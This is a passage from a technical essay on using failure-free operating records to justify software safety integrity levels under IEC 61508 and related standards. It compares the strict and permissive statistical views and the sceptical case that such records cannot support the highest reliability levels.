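
These values are from the 2000 edition. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the 2010 table, except that they give 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That must be a misprint, because higher confidence cannot require fewer hours than the 3 × 10⁶ needed at 95%.

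The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. IEC advises that only people competent in statistical analysis should use the techniques. It also suggests using them to raise software's SIL. For example, software developed to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation in a large number of applications.

Some specialists give figures ten times lower than those in the table. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. Schäbe and Braband's *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) cites IEC 61508 for a SIL 1 requirement of 300,000 hours, but the standard's figure is 3 million. The annex's worked examples confirm that IEC intended the higher figures, since one of them derives 30,000 test cases for SIL 3 at 95% confidence.

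The figures differ because Ladkin and the IEC calculate from opposite ends of the SIL band, which spans a factor of ten. To show that a continuous function meets at least SIL 2, an applicant has to rule out failure rates above the band's upper limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which takes 3 million failure-free hours. Ladkin uses that limit, while the IEC uses the lower limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and arrives at 30 million hours. An applicant who meets the IEC's printed requirement for SIL 2 has therefore supported a failure rate on the border of SIL 3.

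IEC does not explain in the annex why the table allots a component only a tenth of the permitted failure rate. Analog Devices suggests the reason is that the component is only part of a safety function. This makes sense for a pressure transmitter in the reactor trip. But the company also sees a case for using the actual target failure rate where a risk analysis has produced one. A designer who needs a rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2, would then have to show about 5.7 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million.

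The lower edge of the SIL 4 band is also the lowest failure rate that the standard allows anyone to claim. The printed SIL 4 row therefore gives the hours needed to support that rate, although SIL 4 itself requires only a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The choice of edge can determine whether an applicant has enough hours. The client who wanted to use a real-time operating system at SIL 3, and had 10⁸ failure-free hours on it, had more than three times the necessary hours when calculated from the upper edge, but only a third of the hours required by the printed table. Both calculations are correct, but they support different failure rates, so the assessor needs to know which rate the applicant is claiming as well as the SIL and the number of hours.

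An applicant can make an even larger error by counting demands instead of operating hours. Schäbe and Braband apply the SIL 1 threshold to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first accident, and treat these as 50,000 flawless operating hours. That is a sixth of the 300,000 hours they use for SIL 1, and a sixtieth of the printed figure. If an applicant compared the 50,000 treatments with the demand column instead, the total would exceed the printed requirement for SIL 3. That column does not apply here, because it is for low-demand functions and Schäbe and Braband assume that each machine treated 20 patients a day.

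For a true low-demand function, the two columns agree fairly well. Their bands differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. At one demand a year, 30 million hours include roughly 3,000 demands, and 300 identical trips would need ten years in service to collect that many. An applicant can collect them much faster on a test bench, where the same formula applies if the simulated demands occur in the same proportions as real ones. IEC says operating experience can supplement or replace such tests.

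The IEC annex also includes an example coverage calculation for a program that has run at least 7.5 million times at several installations. The analyst estimates that one run in a hundred meets the statistical conditions, which leaves 75,000, and that 4,000 different test runs would exercise everything of interest in the program. If every run is an equally likely draw from those 4,000, the chance that at least one of them has never occurred is about 4,000 × exp(−75,000/4,000), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The figure of 4,000 is hard to justify without the design documents. The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic for a process plant, where dangerous pressures occur far less often than normal ones.

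### Thresholds in other standards and clauses

Other standards, and other parts of Part 7, set minimum operating records that look much easier to achieve. The last column of the table below shows what each record would support at 95% confidence if it contained no failures.

| Rule | Minimum record | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8, for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour | 12 million hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
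| EN 50129 (2003), for SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 1 million hours and two years | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| IEC 61508-7 (2000), B.5.4, field experience | 100,000 hours, one year and ten systems | 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| IEC 61508-7 (2000), C.2.10, less strict example | 300 runs or years | 10⁻² per run or year |
| IEC 61508-7 (2000), C.2.10, stricter example | 690,000 runs or years | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per run or year |

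The car standard, ISO 26262, uses the same mathematics as Annex D but requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. A controller that fails at exactly the target rate would have a 30% chance of running the required hours without a failure, compared with 5% under IEC 61508's 95% rule. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61508 uses the result as evidence about systematic faults, while ISO 26262 uses it to show that random and systematic failures together are rare enough.

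EN 50129 recommends a million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment for SIL 3 and SIL 4, but gives no comparable calculation for these figures. Schäbe and Braband quote the recommendation and remark that it comes without further explanation. About 57 units running continuously would reach a million hours in two years. Such a record supports only a rate in the SIL 1 band. SIL 4 would take 300 million hours, even calculated from the upper edge of its band. The million-hour figure is defensible only because the railway standard also expects evidence from design, a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes.

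Clause B.5.4 lists field experience as one of several measures for avoiding faults during system integration and validation. The clause requires an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least one year of service. Ten systems running continuously would reach 100,000 hours in just under 14 months. That many hours without a failure supports only a failure rate three times the SIL 1 limit, so meeting the clause is not enough to claim a SIL. The requirement for ten applications is more useful, because it exposes the component to a wider range of uses than the same number of hours in one plant would.

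Clause C.2.10 concerns software modules that a developer wants to trust without verifying them again. The 2000 text requires at least a year of service, no safety-related failures, and an operating time or number of demands that suits the SIL. In its two examples, showing a failure rate below 10⁻² per demand or per year at 95% confidence takes 300 failure-free runs or years, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% confidence takes 690,000. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, place the corresponding criteria of the 2010 edition in C.2.10.1.

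These numbers look small only because of their units. A rate of 10⁻² per year is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 300 years is about 2.6 million hours, close to the 3 million that Annex D gives for SIL 1. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per year is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower edge of SIL 4. But someone who reads "300 runs" literally could collect them in five minutes from a routine that executes once a second.

The examples also count failures that are not safety-related, and a single such failure would raise the required number of runs from 300 to about 474. The clause presumably includes these failures because, as IEC notes, a failure that is harmless in one context can be critical in another. IEC also warns that trusted modules will rarely be sufficient as the sole measure.

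### A fleet of 2,000 controllers

A manufacturer with 2,000 identical controllers in continuous service accumulates about 17.5 million operating hours in one year (2,000 × 8,760). Annex D allows the manufacturer to add up hours from different sites, provided the software version is identical to the one in the claim, the operational profiles are similar, and there is an effective system for reporting failures.

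| Dangerous failures | Rate supported after one year, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence | Years to support 10⁻⁷ per hour, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All four rates after one year fall in the SIL 2 band, so a manufacturer who calculates from the band's upper limit can claim SIL 2 by then, even with one failure. The printed table allows no failures, and a year without any is enough only for SIL 1. The fleet reaches the 30 million hours required for SIL 2 after about 20 months, the 300 million for SIL 3 after 17 years, and the 3 billion for SIL 4 after 171 years. At 70% confidence, a carmaker with the same fleet could support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in just over eight months.

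The manufacturer should decide how long to run the fleet before looking at the results. Suppose it plans to stop after 1.7 years if there have been no failures, and otherwise to continue to 2.7 years and pass if there has been only one failure in total. This gives it two chances to pass. Controllers with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour would pass 7.6% of the time, so the actual confidence level would be about 92%.

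Software that only just meets the target will also usually fail the test. At a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet would have an average of three dangerous failures in the first 1.7 years and only a 5% chance of having none. For a 90% chance of no dangerous failures over that period, the true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, about 28 times lower than the rate the manufacturer is trying to demonstrate.

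## When failure-free hours count as evidence: the strict and permissive views

The figures for the fleet of 2,000 controllers are based on the assumption that each one fails at a constant rate, regardless of its history. In 2015, two pairs of specialists disagreed about how much an applicant must prove before making that assumption about software. Ladkin and Littlewood listed conditions and expected the applicant to establish each one rigorously. Schäbe and Braband, who worked for the testing company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, replied that rare failures with independent causes tend towards a constant rate, so the conditions need only hold approximately.

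### The two models behind the formulas

The formula for demands assumes a Bernoulli process, in which each demand either succeeds or fails, the chance of failure never changes, and no outcome affects another. The formula for hours assumes the continuous equivalent, a Poisson process, which is memoryless. If the mean time to the next failure is 1,000 hours now, it will still be 1,000 hours after another year without a failure.

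In a 2017 book chapter, *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin uses an urn to connect these models with an operating record. An engineer puts one ball into the urn for each past run of a program, white if the run succeeded and black if it failed, and writes the input on the ball. The engineer then repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The draws form a Bernoulli process, and in the long run each input turns up in the same proportion as it did in service. The engineer can use the record to predict the next real run only if that run resembles another draw from the same urn.

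Some engineers reject the comparison because a program does not behave randomly. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a reply to Littlewood on a safety mailing list, Tudor (2015) argued that software either works in its context of use or does not, and that a messy world does not make its execution random. Littlewood had already given the usual answer, that the uncertainty comes from the inputs. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, added that a deterministic program can still be unpredictable. For example, a pseudo-random number generator returns the same number for the same prompt, but in practice nobody can predict that number without running the generator.

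The formulas need only the triggers to arrive at random, but the applicant has to give reasons for believing that they do.

### What the strict view requires

Ladkin and Littlewood expect the applicant to show that:

- the software's response depends only on the current input, and not on anything left over from earlier ones (they call such software effectively stateless)
- each run starts from a known state
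- the probability of failure stays constant
- someone detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid
- the inputs in the new use have the same distribution as those in the record
- nothing in the environment affected the software without appearing in the log.

Littlewood insisted that the paper did not advocate the method. He thought the two models were plausible for many systems but clearly did not apply to others, and he wanted users to know what they would have to establish.

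Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, gives a simple example of why the starting state matters. In each run, a program adds three or four to a one-byte counter, which can hold values up to 255 and is never reset. The program works for the first sixty runs or more, and then the counter overflows and the run fails. A run is certain to fail if the counter starts at 255 but not if it starts at zero, so no single failure probability applies to every run. Programmers usually avoid this by resetting all memory before each run.

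Failure detection must be perfect because the formulas apply to all the failures that happened, including any that nobody noticed. In Ladkin's chapter, a blind person draws from an urn that contains only white balls and calls out colours at random. About half the calls are "black", and the sequence of calls is a proper Bernoulli process even though it is unrelated to the colours of the balls.

### The operating system with 10⁸ logged hours

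A client wanted to run SIL 3 software on an existing real-time operating system and had logged 10⁸ failure-free hours. Ladkin and Littlewood thought the figure was unusable because nobody had shown that the operating system's failures follow a Poisson process.

Later in 2015, Ladkin gave a short argument that a software system's failures do not follow a memoryless process. The system is very unlikely to fail in the first few microseconds after start-up, because otherwise nobody could use it. A few microseconds before the end of a sequence that inevitably leads to failure, it is certain to fail. The chance of failure therefore changes over time, whereas in a memoryless process it would be constant.

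This argument is weaker than it looks, because a Poisson process requires the chance of failure to be constant only for an observer who knows nothing more than that the system has not failed yet. The argument assumes an observer who also knows that a failing sequence has begun. The system is safe for a few microseconds after start-up, but that hardly matters in a run of several months. Ladkin himself expected that someone could get round the example, and said there were deeper characteristics to consider.

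The input is a more serious difficulty. An operating system keeps data in memory while it runs, so its response to one request can depend on all the earlier ones. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial. The input to that trial is everything that arrives during the run, including its order and timing. The applicant has to convert the clock times in the log to relative times, because a clock time never recurs. Even then, two runs will hardly ever have the same sequence. The log contains each sequence once and omits nearly all the others that could occur. Ladkin and Littlewood concluded that the new use would have to produce exactly this sparse set of sequences, and they could not see how anyone would demonstrate that.

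The Linux kernel also deliberately leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so a run does not begin from a defined state. Annex D nevertheless names operating systems among the software for which its approach is particularly appropriate. Ladkin called that sentence "woefully misleading" when presenting his work with Littlewood in February 2016.

Counting runs instead of hours gives the same numerical result. If each run lasts a year, 10⁸ hours contain about 11,400 runs, which support a failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per run at 95% confidence, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

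The formula does not require inputs to recur either. A pollster can estimate a national vote from a random sample without interviewing most of the voters. If the 11,400 sequences are independent draws from some distribution, a failure-free record supports an upper bound on how often failing sequences occur in that distribution, including sequences nobody has seen yet. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore ask for too much when they require the same sequences to recur. But the applicant still has to show that the new plant's sequences come from the same distribution, which is hard when every observation is unique.

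### A hidden mode and a hidden input

Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a specific combination of inputs. In this mode the software returns internal data for the maintainers, and its critical function routinely fails. The developers know the combination, but a customer may not. The record the customer receives usually leaves out maintenance sessions because they were not part of operational use.

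Software with a failure-free record will still fail occasionally if the customer's plant reproduces the recorded inputs but sometimes adds one combination that triggers a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore conclude that "identical" must be taken literally when comparing the old and new uses.

At the higher safety integrity levels, an applicant needs something close to the strict rule in practice, although a weaker rule would do in theory. If the new plant follows the recorded pattern except for some unrecorded inputs, the failure rate cannot rise by more than the rate at which those inputs occur. The difference is therefore harmless if that rate is small compared with the failure rate the applicant is claiming. For SIL 3, it must be small compared with 10⁻⁷ per hour. A combination of inputs that occurs once a year has a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over a thousand times too high. An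 engineer comparing two plants has little hope of ruling out a difference that appears once in a thousand years.

The last condition on the list concerns influences that nobody thought to log. Assessors were once checking whether some moderately critical software depended on its surroundings. The developer assured them that it did not use GPS, since it had no need to know its location and the developer had avoided library functions known to use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

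Ladkin's 2022 article recounts a similar trial in which experimenters jammed GPS in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar was among the things that stopped working. Its manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS for timing.

If GPS signals were always available during the recorded service, no number of hours would reveal this dependence. Ladkin and Littlewood want very high assurance that no such factor is hidden in the record. An applicant can get that assurance only by analysing the design or by running experiments like the one with the jammer.

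### How a monitor with memory can qualify

Taken literally, the requirement for stateless software would exclude almost all safety-related software, as Ladkin and Littlewood acknowledge. For example, a monitor that acts when a reactor heats up too fast has to store earlier temperatures to calculate the rise.

Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by dividing the monitor into two functions. A calculating function stores time-stamped temperatures and works out how fast the temperature is rising. When this rate exceeds a threshold, the calculating function starts a protective function, which stores nothing between activations. The successes and failures of the protective function form a Bernoulli process, so Ladkin and Littlewood apply the formulas to the monitor as a whole.

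Some nuclear protection systems qualify for a similar reason. They collect readings over a period shorter than the time between demands, and return to their initial state after acting. Software that resets itself at intervals can also qualify if the applicant treats everything since the last reset as one input.

The applicant must prove that the reset always happens, or identify and exclude every run in which it did not. The applicant may also have to exclude runs in which the calculating function failed, but must first check that this failure did not hide a failure of the protective function. Excluding a run with a hidden protective failure would make the record look better than it was.

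In his later paper, Ladkin requires the process to be "memoryless" rather than the software to be stateless, and says the restriction is less severe than it first appears. A general-purpose operating system would not meet this requirement, but the high-pressure trip described earlier probably would, because it compares current readings with a limit, acts within half a second and may then wait years for another demand.

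### Why rare failures tend towards a constant rate

Schäbe and Braband allow for memory from the start by modelling each output as a fixed function of the current input and all the earlier ones. Each possible input history therefore determines whether the output is correct, and in reasonably good software only a tiny minority of histories lead to an incorrect one. As inputs arrive, the program moves from one history to the next and occasionally reaches one that ends in failure. The times between such rare events usually follow an exponential distribution, as a Poisson process requires.

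They support this with a theorem about sums. Suppose *Xᵢ*(*t*) is the number of failures that fault *i* has caused by time *t*. The times between failures from one fault can follow any distribution, provided they are independent of each other. The software's total number of failures is

*X*(*t*) = the sum of *Xᵢ*(*t*) over all faults.

The mathematician Bronius Grigelionis proved in 1963 that as the number of such counts grows, their total approaches a Poisson process with a constant rate λ if:

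- the faults trigger independently of each other
- their individual rates add up to λ
- each fault has a negligible chance of triggering in any given period.

Schäbe and Braband compare this to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent influences approaches a normal distribution, whatever their individual distributions, as long as none dominates.

A related theorem, by Lucien Le Cam, limits the error in the approximation. If independent faults have probabilities *pᵢ* of triggering during a period, the number that trigger is approximately Poisson, and the differences between the true and Poisson probabilities add up to less than twice the sum of *pᵢ*². Jones (2022), in *Two Preprints*, used the theorem to object to Ladkin that tossing a single coin is too simple a model, because real software contains many mistakes, each with its own probability of triggering. But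 on any one demand the program either fails or does not, so these probabilities combine into one, and the theorem also supports the permissive view.

Suppose there are 100 faults, each with a 1% chance of triggering in a year. On average, one will trigger. The chance of a year without failures is 36.6%, and the Poisson formula gives 36.8%. Across all possible numbers of failures, the differences between the actual probabilities and the Poisson ones add up to less than 0.02. A single fault that is certain to trigger during the year also gives an average of one, but then the chance of a year without failures is zero.

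While writing their paper, Schäbe and Braband discovered that Littlewood had obtained similar results in the 1970s. He studied programs made of modules that pass control to one another, and found that a program's failures approach a Poisson process if they are much rarer than the transfers of control. Schäbe and Braband quote his remark that this gives the reliability engineer "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution. They wanted standards committees to set minimum requirements on this basis and assessors to make sure applicants meet them.

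Their minimum requirements are still demanding. The environment must act on the component at random, be typical of its use and not change significantly. The components in the record must be similar to each other, and one with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. Every failure must be observable, and the record must include every failure and all the time each unit spends in and out of service. The system must restart after a failure and continue operating.

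The software must also already be well tested and reasonably free of errors, because the theorem applies only to rare failures. This requirement is awkward for applicants who rely on the operating record because they have little other evidence that failures are rare.

### Which objections the theorem removes

Limit theorems remove much of the difficulty with internal state. A program can retain state between inputs, as long as the effects of old inputs fade long before another failure is likely. Schäbe and Braband treat a random-number generator inside the software like an external random influence, so the Linux kernel's uninitialised memory is not an obstacle in itself.

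They also describe a fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine that resembles Ladkin's counter. The software was supposed to set a variable to a fixed non-zero value, but added one to it instead. Occasionally the variable overflowed to zero and the machine skipped its safety checks. The failures appeared random to an outsider because they depended on the operators' actions as well as on the variable, so state left over from earlier operation does not always rule out a Poisson model.

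The theorem does not help when the passage of time or a shared event triggers the fault. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that fails on 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to this program, and that nothing can be inferred from its handling of past dates about how it will handle future ones.

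The statistics hold for a single copy. At 95% confidence, 35,040 failure-free hours support only a rate below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one failure in four years is a rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. But 1,000 copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, which appear to support a rate below 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. All 1,000 would then fail on the same day, making the true average rate more than 300 times higher. An applicant can add up the hours of separate devices only if nothing makes the devices fail together. A regional loss of GPS signals would also cause simultaneous failures in devices with a hidden dependence on them.

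The theorem also does not show that a record applies to a new plant. It gives a reason to expect a constant failure rate, but the value of that rate depends on how the software is used. Schäbe and Braband accept this and require similar environments. But two plants can seem similar and still differ in how often they produce the combination that switches on the maintenance mode. Several well-known accidents happened after software was reused in conditions that had seemed similar enough.

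Ladkin moved partly towards the permissive view. In his October 2015 paper, he noted that Braband had successfully applied extensions of the basic methods in industry. He listed "some limit theorems" among the things that work in his 2016 talk, and accepted in the 2017 chapter that the conditions may be relaxed, "maybe considerably". Schäbe and Braband have the better case on internal state, because fading memory can replace a complete reset. But no limit theorem can rule out problems with inputs or hidden dependencies, so Ladkin and Littlewood are more convincing there.

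### When failures come in bursts

An assessor may think that demands are probably independent without being sure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates how much this doubt matters. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), lists reasons why demands might not be independent. A plant's inputs may drift into a region where the program fails and stay there for a while. One failure may corrupt stored data and cause the next, or conditions may become steadily more stressful. Successes can also cluster if all the tests are too easy, or if whatever checks the results misses failures.

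Their model has two quantities. Each demand has an overall probability *p* of failing, and a demand that follows a failure fails with probability *r*. If *r* equals *p*, demands are independent, and if *r* is larger, failures come in bursts. The chance of *n* clean demands in a row is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹.

For small *p* this is close to exp(−*n*(1 − *r*)*p*), so 95% confidence takes about 3/((1 − *r*)*p*) failure-free demands instead of 3/*p*. If bursts contain ten failures on average, *r* is 0.9, and the number of demands needed to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ rises from 3,000 to 30,000. If *r* is 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

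The assessor does not know *r*, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. In one example, the assessor is initially 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to know whether it is below 10⁻⁴, the limit for SIL 4.

In a simplified version with three possibilities, the assessor gives a 75% chance that the system fails each demand independently with probability 10⁻⁵, and a 20% chance that it fails independently with probability just above 10⁻⁴. The remaining 5% is for a system that fails its first demand with probability just above 10⁻⁴ and then repeats that first outcome forever. An assessor who did not doubt independence would give 25% to the independent system that exceeds the 10⁻⁴ limit.

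| Clean demands | Confidence that the limit is met, no doubt about independence | Same, with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The first failure-free demands raise confidence because they mostly rule out a system that misses the limit and whose results are independent from one demand to the next. But even a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is very unlikely to complete a million independent demands without a failure. A system that simply repeats its first result can easily do so if that result was a success, and this explanation becomes more plausible as the failure-free record grows.

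Salako and Zhao prove that, in their model with a continuous prior, confidence eventually falls towards zero if the assessor allows any chance of bursts. The fall stops if the assessor also allows some chance that the software has no faults. For a simple nuclear protection system that the assessor is 70% sure is fault-free, confidence levels off at about 93% when the assessor has a 5% doubt about independence. Some failures can leave an assessor more confident than a failure-free record would, because a failure followed by successes shows that the system does not just repeat its first outcome.

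The model covers demands but not continuous operation, and it cannot represent a seasonal pattern or a software update because it links each demand only to the one before. The fall in confidence depends on an extreme case that engineers can sometimes exclude. If the high-pressure trip provably resets between demands, its memory cannot carry a failure from one demand to the next, but the assessor must still check that the demands were realistic and that someone would have noticed a failure. In the simplified example, evidence that removed the 5% doubt would raise confidence after 30,000 clean demands from 90% to 98%.

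## The sceptical position: operating history cannot support the highest levels

Even if an assessor accepts that a program's failures follow a constant rate, the applicant still needs enough hours of operation. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that nobody can collect enough hours for the most critical software before it enters service. They were thinking mainly of civil aircraft, for which regulators wanted fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A supplier who has already sold thousands of copies of a program is better placed to collect those hours than an aircraft maker with a prototype, so the arguments do not apply unchanged to proven in use.

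### A test lasting a million years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center called failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliable". In continuous mode, that range covers SIL 3 and SIL 4. They called rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour moderate, a range that includes SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Butler and Finelli's main example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Ten copies would take 114,000 years and 10,000 copies 114 years. They thought that test budgets for such expensive systems would rarely cover more than ten copies.

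This target amounts to 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, a tenth of the lowest rate that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim. At the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten copies would still run for 114 years on average before one failed, but 10,000 copies would run for only six weeks.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether a tester could save time by correcting faults and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs per second, the flight target requires a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the extended line reaches after 23 corrections. Finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding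 the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli conceded one exception. A system that receives few inputs needs less testing if the tester can present those inputs much faster than they arrive in service. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the same target would take 16 months. They set such systems aside because these are not usually real-time systems, but a reactor trip system that acts once a year has the same advantage.

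The table below applies the 3/λ rule to the upper limit of each band, at 95% confidence and with no failures. It assumes five years of service, one real demand a year on each trip, and ten minutes to simulate a demand.

| Level | Copies of a continuous controller | Copies of a low-demand trip | Time on one test bench for the same number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 hours |
| SIL 2 | 69 | 60 | 2 days |
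| SIL 3 | 685 | 600 | 3 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 6,850 | 6,000 | 7 months |

All these figures are ten times higher if the assessor uses the hours and demands printed in Annex D. A company with a few dozen large controllers in service therefore cannot support SIL 3 from its operating hours. A maker of pressure transmitters with 50,000 identical units in the field would accumulate enough hours for SIL 4 in about eight months, if every hour could be counted. For low-demand functions, realistic simulated demands can support SIL 4.

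With a single copy of the software, the difficulty begins at failure rates too high even for SIL 1. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Bishop, 2020) replies to Martyn Thomas's estimate that a tester could demonstrate a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours at 99% confidence in about 200 days. Thomas thought the problems escalated rapidly from 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is still ten times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

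### Three versions and a vote

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. The software equivalent is to have three teams each write a program separately from the same specification and let a voter take the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input.

If each version fails with probability *p* per execution, independently of the others, the voted system fails with probability of about 3*p*². Butler and Finelli's example has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and one execution per second, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, close to SIL 4. Each version alone would fail about once in 280 hours, so a tester could measure its failure rate within weeks.

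If two versions cannot be assumed to fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². To narrow that range, the tester has to measure how often the versions fail together. Every joint failure is a system failure, so in a system that fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, joint failures must be at least as rare, and measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

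Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures. A tester who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

Experiments have shown that independence is a poor assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to go wrong on the same ones. Voting still helps. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's later analysis of the same data, which found that three voted versions were five to nine times more reliable than one, a gain smaller than the width of one SIL band.

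### Why a clean record gives even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much longer a program will run without failure after *t*₀ failure-free hours. They used Bayesian inference to update an observer's beliefs about the failure rate λ.

As before, the chance of a clean record of *t*₀ hours is exp(−λ*t*₀). Suppose the observer begins with no information and gives every possible rate equal weight. After seeing the record, the observer should weight each rate in proportion to exp(−λ*t*₀). Scaling these weights so that they total one gives the density *t*₀ exp(−λ*t*₀). The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is the average of exp(−λ*t*) over that density:

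∫ exp(−λ*t*) *t*₀ exp(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), for λ from zero to infinity.

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half. A controller that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running another ten without failure, and a 91% chance of running one more year. An observer must see 10⁹ failure-free hours before giving even odds of another 10⁹.

This result is consistent with the 3/λ rule, although it seems more pessimistic. Under the same starting beliefs, the probability that λ is below 3/*t*₀ is 95%. The chance of no failure is only 50% because it covers a future period as long as the whole record, and a new user seldom needs that much. If a fleet has run for 30 million hours without a failure and a customer wants one more controller to run for 20 years under the same conditions, the formula gives a 99.4% chance of no failure.

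The starting beliefs are the weakest part of the derivation. Giving every failure rate equal weight puts a thousand times more weight on the range from zero to 10⁻⁵ per hour than on the range from zero to 10⁻⁸, which is hardly neutral. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this was rather unrealistic, so they also examined observers with stronger beliefs. They asked how confident an observer would have to be before a test of 1,000 failure-free hours to conclude afterwards that the program had an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer had to start at 46% in one example and 49.9% in another, so the test added very little confidence.

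A developer's past success cannot easily justify such strong beliefs. If all *n* earlier products met the target, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target, which may be one failure in a hundred million hours. The calculation also assumes that all ten earlier products were shown to meet the target.

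Faults that rarely cause errors make it harder to support the highest levels from operating history. Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Adams published on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. One such fault contributes 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 3 band if the failures are dangerous. A hundred of them would put the program in the SIL 1 band, and correcting any one of them would barely change the failure rate.

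### What had changed by 2011

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument after about twenty years and still thought it was right. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the checking program could detect wrong answers.

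Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, whereas the proposed UK EPR reactor needed 10⁻⁹. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL allowed someone to claim about a system's reliability.

Other writers had claimed that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They replied that they had never proposed one, and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor trip and to an air traffic control network. The reliability claim an assessor can support depends on the system and on how much evidence the applicant can collect. If they were writing the 1993 paper again, they would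 put more emphasis on confidence, including doubts about the assumptions behind a claim.

### Whether software has a failure rate at all

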